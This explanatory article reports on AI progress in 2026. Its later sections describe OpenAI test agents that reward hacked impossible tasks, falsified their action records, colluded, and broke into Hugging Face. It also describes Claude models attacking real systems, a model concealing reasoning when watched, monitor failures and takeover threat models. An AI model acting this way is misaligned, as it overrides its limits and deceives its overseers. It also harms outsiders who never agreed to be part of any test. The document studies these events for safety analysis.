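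The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the prime numbers, those divisible only by one and themselves. It implies that primes are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* reports that the work took about six weeks. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that within a day two independent groups had announced "full confidence" in it. The proof also establishes a broader version of the hypothesis, on which large parts of number theory depend.

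Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge began with a result that Sergei Stepanov proved in 1969, a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. Stepanov's method relies on a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. A machine-written draft of the full argument runs to more than 250,000 pages.

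Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Some forecasters had thought the hypothesis would remain open until 2035, and a month before the proof, Terence Tao, perhaps the most admired living mathematician, suggested that people and AI together might settle it by 2050. These results refute the idea that AI can only repeat what people have already worked out. They should also make critics more hesitant to claim that a particular intellectual task will be beyond AI for decades. But they don't show that AI can choose a good research programme without help, because the approach was picked by a mathematician who had dreamed for years of solving the problem.

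### Why mathematics suits AI

Both proofs have versions that a computer can check. Alpöge used Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician or a model writes out an argument so that software can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. This means people don't have to review failed attempts. Suppose an AI has only a 0.1 percent chance of proving a difficult step on each attempt. In 10,000 independent attempts, it would succeed about ten times on average and almost certainly at least once, and Lean would identify the successes automatically. Without a checker, somebody would have to find about ten sound arguments among 10,000 that might all look convincing.

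A proof checker also helps in training, because developers can reward a model each time its proof passes. Cheating is harder than on an ordinary programming test, but Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the intended one, so a model could prove an easier statement that looks almost the same. Reviewers therefore had to compare the theorem in Alpöge's file with the Riemann hypothesis and look for extra assumptions. They could do that without reading all 17 million lines, because the statement of the theorem is far shorter than its proof.

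Research on AI has some of the same advantages. Researchers can check whether a program runs and whether a model's test score has improved. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, expects AI to automate AI research as it has automated mathematics, with much faster progress within a year or two. His comparison is convincing for writing code and running small experiments with a clear measure of success. But a training method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and finding out may take weeks and many expensive chips. A proof that passes Lean, by contrast, remains valid however anyone later uses it.

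### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI speeds up the company's research. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and internal surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and usually a clear way to score the result. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

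The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). The figure is high partly because of unreleased models. Anthropic's own estimate, published with its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7.

The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warning that the index favours tasks that are easy to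 check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make its later pace look more impressive. But METR may have underestimated the speed-up if AI is taking over more research tasks and still increasing the pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but thinks other causes were probably important in late 2025. AI mostly assists people, who still direct the work.

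Anthropic's employees give much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers this very weak evidence, and it has good reason to distrust people's impressions. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes METR's 2025 randomised trial, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks. They thought AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use it. AI has improved so much since then that we shouldn't expect the same slowdown today, but people may still misjudge how much it helps them.

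Even accurate reports of personal productivity would not show how fast the company's research moves. If a project needs 40 hours of coding and 60 hours of other work, and AI makes the coding 23 times as fast, the project still takes nearly 62 hours, so it finishes about 1.6 times as fast. In July, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold increase in code output might mean at Anthropic. One possibility was that coding had become at least 23 times as fast and researchers had moved their time to other tasks that were holding them up. Another was that coding had sped up much less but the extra code was very valuable. The amount of code alone is not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

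Outsiders can check only part of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" to go faster. That is a sensible safety reason, though McCandlish also said the information was commercially sensitive. METR's judgement is still independent, since it took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

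Anthropic has also changed its public position. METR found that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has seen, and Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". Because the announcement is partly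 a forecast, it shouldn't count as a second measurement confirming METR's.

### Choosing the next experiment

Much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately, using eight open-ended AI research tasks, each with a fixed problem. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to do next. The coding agent is always the same, so a model gets no advantage from being a better programmer. The work stops after 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours in all.

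For comparison, Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt on each. The score measures computing efficiency, so a model that matches the expert's result with half the experimental computing scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 very probably beat the best experts on this measure, but the margin is quite uncertain.

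Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final performance on the same tasks has kept to its old trend, doubling every 14.6 months. The two trends can differ because a model may reach the expert's result after far fewer experiments without getting much further by the end. Quoting only the three-month figure therefore makes progress in research ability look much faster than it does when measured by final performance.

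TasteVal also gives the model its problem, whereas a research leader has to decide which problems deserve months of work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had judged. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with those judgements 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. This is a real weakness in the model, but the test measures agreement with researchers rather than which proposals would have worked, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

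Anthropic describes a similar gap inside the company. It says Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals. The Riemann proof fits this description well.

### When improvement feeds on itself

A simple model shows what an explosion would require. Let R be all the research done so far, and let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed number of computers can do with it. Suppose A is proportional to R raised to the power r. The number r measures how strongly efficiency responds to research. If r is 2, doubling R makes software four times as efficient, and if r is 0.5, it makes software only about 1.4 times as efficient.

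Now suppose that AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to A. Each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, because the easier ideas have already been found. But AI also does research twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

If r is 2, this factor is about 0.71. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the next takes 4.2, then 3, then 2.1, and an endless series of doublings would fit into about 20.5 months, including the first. If r is 0.5, the factor is 2, so the doublings take 6 months, then a year, then two years. The critical value of r is 1, at which every doubling takes the same time.

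| Payoff from research (r) | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to become 32 times as efficient | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 15.5 years | About 510 years |

Good's argument that machines would design better machines is consistent with both r = 2 and r = 0.5. His claim that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow therefore depended on the value of r, which he didn't know.

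In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. Most of that range, including the central estimate, implies acceleration, but the lower part doesn't. A better estimate is hard to get because companies were adding both researchers and computers as software improved, which makes it difficult to tell how much each contributed.

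The model also makes several strong assumptions. It holds the number of computers fixed, so it probably underestimates the speed of progress, since companies are still building data centres. It also assumes that AI does all the research and that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research, which may overestimate the speed. It keeps r constant, though returns could start high and fall once researchers had found the best ideas. The doublings cannot continue forever as they do in the model, because no software can become infinitely efficient, but this limit would offer little reassurance if efficiency had already improved a thousandfold.

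### From one speed-up to the next

We can't infer r from METR's twofold figure, because a single large boost could produce the same result. The figure compares the pace of progress before and after AI became very useful to researchers. A company that has accumulated 20 units of research and adds 10 a year increases its total by 50 percent that year. If AI then doubles its output to 20 units a year, the total grows by 100 percent in the first year. But if AI's help stays the same, growth falls to 50 percent in the second year and 33 percent in the third. Progress stays fast only if AI keeps becoming more useful to research.

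There are signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Staff at Anthropic reported twice the productivity gain from the newest internal model that they had reported a few months earlier, though METR gives such reports little weight. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people, less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation from Anthropic's data has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that research nearly fully automated by the end of the year.

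These dates should be taken seriously, partly because cautious experts have recently underestimated the pace of progress. Zvi notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But a forecast of full automation depends on AI taking over tasks that need judgement, which it is still bad at, about as quickly as it took over coding. OpenAI's own target for a capable AI researcher, March 2028, is later than Todd's date. The present evidence makes an intelligence explosion in the next few years a serious possibility, and much more plausible than it was a year ago, but doesn't show that one has begun.

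### Chips, experiments and judgement

Critics of the intelligence explosion often point to scarce computing power. An AI can propose a thousand new training methods in an afternoon, but testing them requires the same chips that companies need for training models and serving customers. Without more chips, most of the ideas have to wait. Better judgement about experiments helps, and a TasteVal score of 2.3 has the same effect as having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. More efficient software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. Both help less if the crucial tests have to be as large as the newest models, which keep growing.

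One forecast based on this objection already looks doubtful. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 forum post, argued that recent progress had depended on spending a rapidly growing share of computing on reinforcement learning (training by reward). Once that share was large, it could not keep growing so fast, so progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. But progress at Anthropic had sped up by October 2026, and METR found no sign of a major limit from chips, data or ideas in the next twelve months. METR lacks confidence in this finding because its view of the limits changed several times during the assessment. A slowdown in 2027 is still quite possible.

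Slow experiments could also limit progress, however clever the researcher. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models a researcher who sometimes recognises the best idea and otherwise chooses at random. If one idea in ten is good, a researcher who recognises the best one 10 percent of the time will choose a good idea on 19 percent of attempts. A perfect researcher always chooses a good one, and so progresses only about 5.3 times as fast. Even if good ideas were extremely rare, the advantage would never exceed tenfold, because the weaker researcher would still recognise the best idea one time in ten.

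In Luuk's simulations, a perfect researcher needed 902 units of time to finish when experiments were slow and physical, and 9.4 when they were fast and digital. Rules requiring permission for certain steps also reduced the advantage of intelligence. In the digital case, a highly intelligent system was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one without these rules, and 2.8 times as fast with them.

In the model, intelligence is only the ability to choose well from a list of ideas, and the cap depends on that definition. Real researchers also invent better ideas and design single experiments to answer several questions, and a company can run many experiments in parallel. Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker for purely digital work. Since most AI research is digital, the argument is stronger against a sudden leap in biology or manufacturing than against rapid improvement in software.

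Work that is hard to check could be a more lasting obstacle. Training improves a model fastest where a program can score its answers, and nearly all the strongest results of 2026 are proofs, test scores and code that runs, which programs can check. No program can quickly score a decision about whether a research direction is worth two years or whether a new model is safe to use. AI might learn to make such decisions from slower feedback or by building on the skills it already has, as people do. If it doesn't, human researchers will still have to do part of the work. If that part were 5 percent of the original effort and people got no faster at it, even infinitely fast AI could make the whole process at most 20 times faster. This limit would prevent a runaway explosion, but ten years of research could still be done in six months.

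## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Faster research could produce very capable AI without showing whether it would stay within the limits people set. The best-known evidence comes from an accident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of the agents, without being told to, left their test environment and broke into the systems of outside companies, chiefly the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. Both people who fear an AI takeover and people who think that fear is overblown cite the accident.

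Most of the public facts come from two reports published on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's own account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. Two of them work at METR and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research; both organizations study AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment for the work, and obtained about 1,300 transcripts. Most were far too long for a person to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out, so many of their figures are rough.

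### What the agents wanted

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to get a secret piece of text. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and many were probably impossible. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

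The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. This strongly suggests that impossible tasks drove the behaviour, since an agent that could do its task had little reason to look elsewhere.

The agents entered Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They could already work out the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained each one in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing. Many people first assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, later corrected its reports on this point.

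The agents also learned to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain small tests of this. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents were trying to fool the scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that they meant to hide from people.

All this looks like reward hacking on a very large scale, but some of it went beyond seeking a higher score. An automated analysis of the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 66 as having a broader interest in credentials or other resources that agents could share, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do. OpenAI suspects that the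 unauthorised communication began because it had trained its models to work in teams, and they carried the habit over to tests where they were supposed to work alone. That explanation doesn't require a hidden plan, but acquiring access because it may be useful later is the instrumental behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument predicts, though here it was small in scale and short-lived.

### Agents that objected

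Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, objecting that this would manipulate a real person, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it.

Most objections had less effect. One agent wrote that it should not harm outside systems and paused, but carried on when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents exchanging messages during the main attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person what was happening, and none in which an agent tried to. Some thought reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

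The refusals are evidence against the idea that training gives models aims unconnected to human values, since the models recognised the problem and some acted on it. But objections that models drop when other agents join in give little protection against a group.

### How long it went unnoticed

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team repaired it and testing resumed, but the people in charge did not realise the agents had been communicating.

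The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported a break-in and about seven weeks after OpenAI's own team had seen the first signs. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* explains that a different set of agents set off the alarm by hacking OpenAI itself. Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face, including the ones coordinating the attack, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Nobody knows why, and OpenAI did not knowingly stop them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

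The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and access to the company's messaging system. They also broke into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal and into an account on another service. The known damage was modest by the standards of criminal hacking, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. The harm fell mostly on outsiders who had not agreed to be part of a test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for full details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

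The agents ran without several of OpenAI's normal safeguards: the standing instructions and filters built into its products, automatic review of risky actions, and the monitoring of written reasoning that it already used on many training runs. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the ordinary ChatGPT setup reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

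That is a large improvement, but the number of agents matters too. If a company runs 20,000 agents and 5 percent of them would break out without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction lowers the number that break out from 1,000 to ten. Ten are much easier to stop, but in July a single agent set up the main message board.

### A rehearsal, an act of negligence or an early warning

Christiano discussed the break-in in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks he gave in Toronto in November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the lectures, he thinks the break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He thinks the main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. In the takeover he describes, AI systems pursuing their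 own goals would be in charge, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military.

Christiano expects the missing elements to appear because current training produces models that pursue high scores. A more capable model that pursued them too might identify the people who could correct it or switch it off as obstacles. In October he described the harms so far as "very small-scale" but said that much more powerful systems could cause irreversible ones, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

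Christiano sees a high risk of a takeover within three years and some risk within six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He would put the odds at roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes the podcast's host as saying that Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI will be powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year. That forecast would be hard to check, because nobody can directly observe such power unless an AI uses it.

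Christiano is right that the agents did many things a takeover would require, such as pooling their work, collecting access and overriding objections. But agents could take these same steps for different goals, and the danger depends mostly on the goal. When Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait, and another told the rest that a credential had stopped working. Neither treated the people responsible as opponents. This is only weak evidence about how agents would respond to people who got in their way, since people had hardly interfered until then and the coordinating agents had already stopped.

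Many security specialists see the accident as negligence by OpenAI. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* calls it "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins objected even to OpenAI's tone, telling Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the company's first disclosure was more publicity than apology. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* also blames failed safeguards and says there is no sign that rogue agents are about to take over.

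The missed warnings strongly support the charge of negligence, but OpenAI had tested the enclosure, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Negligence also better explains how the agents could escape than why they tried. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several reasons people give for playing down the accident, including the missing guardrails and the botched test, and replies that these overlook the misaligned AI. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Better security would have prevented the break-in, but so would agents that gave up on impossible tasks, so neither failure makes the other unimportant.

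Narayanan and Kapoor mostly side with the specialists, but in AI as Normal Technology they add that controlling more capable agents will take new research and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. They consider hacking an urgent danger because agents can do it by themselves. They compare what may be coming to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that disabled thousands of computers in 1988. They also count the accident at Hugging Face, which did little damage, as support for their continuity hypothesis, which holds that people will see danger coming.

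The low damage is less reassuring than it may seem. The agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and could probably have done far more harm, but they were looking for clues about a scorer. A group with the same abilities and a destructive aim would not have needed a better model. If agents can do far more harm than they actually cause, the damage from past accidents is a poor guide to how bad the next one will be.

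| Reading | What it predicts next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: much of the course of a takeover attempt | More capable agents break out on a larger scale and begin to treat people as obstacles | Much more capable agents that keep to their limits even when breaking them would pay |
| Security specialists: negligence | Companies that take ordinary precautions stop having such accidents | An escape from a test that independent experts had judged secure |
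| Narayanan and Kapoor: mainly a security failure, and an early warning | Further accidents get somewhat worse, but people notice them before serious harm | A disaster with no smaller accidents before it, or months of successful concealment |

### Similar incidents at other companies

After OpenAI's accident, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own AI systems had also gone rogue, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

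The most detailed comparison is Anthropic's September assessment of four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. As at OpenAI, the usual protections against hacking were off. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise and deleted some of the company's records.

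Anthropic blames recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to complete a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the systems were real, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

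Each incident involved a single agent pursuing its assigned task. Anthropic found no coordination, no wider goals and no attempt to hide what the models had done. These incidents fit Christiano's reading less well than OpenAI's accident does, and they fit the charge of negligence better because access really had been left open. But security failure alone doesn't explain why, in Anthropic's later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

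Those rates also matter for interpreting how rare the real incidents were. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and six of them, or one in 23,500, involved an attack on a real target. Most of the runs probably gave the model no opportunity for such an attack, so the low rate doesn't show that the model is safe. Only tests that tempt a model to misbehave can show whether its clean record comes from good behavior or from a lack of temptation.

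Anthropic also had to correct its July explanation that Claude apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The same caution applies to the finding that OpenAI's agents rarely tried to deceive people, since it also rests largely on the agents' written reasoning. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently.

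### A test of hacking ability

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a test of AI models' hacking ability. The institute had spent five months building the test, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

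Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that a model never fails, since one that succeeded 78 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of such a streak. But the result is a striking change from April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier and easier network. AISI reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' systems. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended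 organisation, but he urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

The research model behind most of the July break-in was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the best models of December are probably much better at hacking than the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They are not necessarily more likely to misbehave. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, which suggests that models can become more capable and better behaved at the same time.

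### Ability without an aim to harm people

A prediction of catastrophe has to answer four questions, including whether AI has the capability and the opportunity to cause one. The evidence of capability is now strong for hacking, since agents can find unknown flaws, divide up work and get through serious defences without human direction. This is much weaker evidence of the other abilities that extinction would require, such as making weapons or running a power grid. The accidents also show that agents have the opportunity, at least on computer networks. In tests at several leading companies, agents reached outside systems that their developers never meant them to touch.

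OpenAI's defences failed repeatedly, but Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents within days, and the protections that OpenAI had left off seem to work well against models like the ones involved. They may not work as well against a model that is trying to evade them. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's own reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

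The accidents show that agents will knowingly break rules and put strangers at risk to complete a task. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's investigation found an agent that aimed to hurt people or take power from them. In the extinction prediction, people die as a side effect, so an AI wouldn't strictly need such an aim, but it would need aims much larger and longer-lasting than a good score on a test.

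A person could give an AI a harmful aim even if it hasn't developed one itself. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its July agents' hacking ability soon, and a criminal running such a model would only need it to follow instructions.

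## Warnings from inside AI companies and estimates of doom

Jacob Coxon's resignation brought the fear of AI to a far larger audience two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and on 8 September 2026 he wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 100 million views within days. Over the next three months, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, while other powerful people, including the president of the United States, dismissed the danger.

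### The warnings and the denials

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. Coxon said Anthropic's staff had grasped it but raced anyway because they expected any rival to be less responsible.

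Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic then backed him. Evan Hubinger, who led its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called the godfather of AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams.

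*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published four days after Coxon's post, asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents at Hugging Face had shown how a misaligned group might behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His warning is more useful than most because he specifies a harm and a timeframe, though the harm falls far short of extinction.

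Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian states. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for his proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

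In November Meta's Alexander Wang published a post announcing the arrival of superintelligence. In the same post, he warned that people could lose control of it and urged the industry to leave its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, led the opposition to these warnings. In July he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense", and in September he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* reports that he wants companies to go as fast as they can but never ship unsafe products. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in an August manifesto that people overstate the danger of AI and that concentrated control of it is the bigger threat. Trump calls fears of rogue AI a hoax, according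 to an opinion column in the Financial Express.

### What the companies did

OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. According to Rodriguez in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. Rodriguez adds that OpenAI released the model even though the testers had told the company they could not say whether it was safe. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

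On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models and promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new one for research on making models more capable. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a law that would include risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the general pace of AI development.

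*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or slightly more. The effect is small, even in a race where rivals are a few months apart, because most of the work that leads to those capabilities continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, because it would apply to every new model. The same forecasters expect that policy to push back full automation of AI research by about two weeks. They expect a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants in law, to push it back by about two months.

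Outsiders cannot easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's hostile blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. Yet the blogger accepts that there was a real delay. Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

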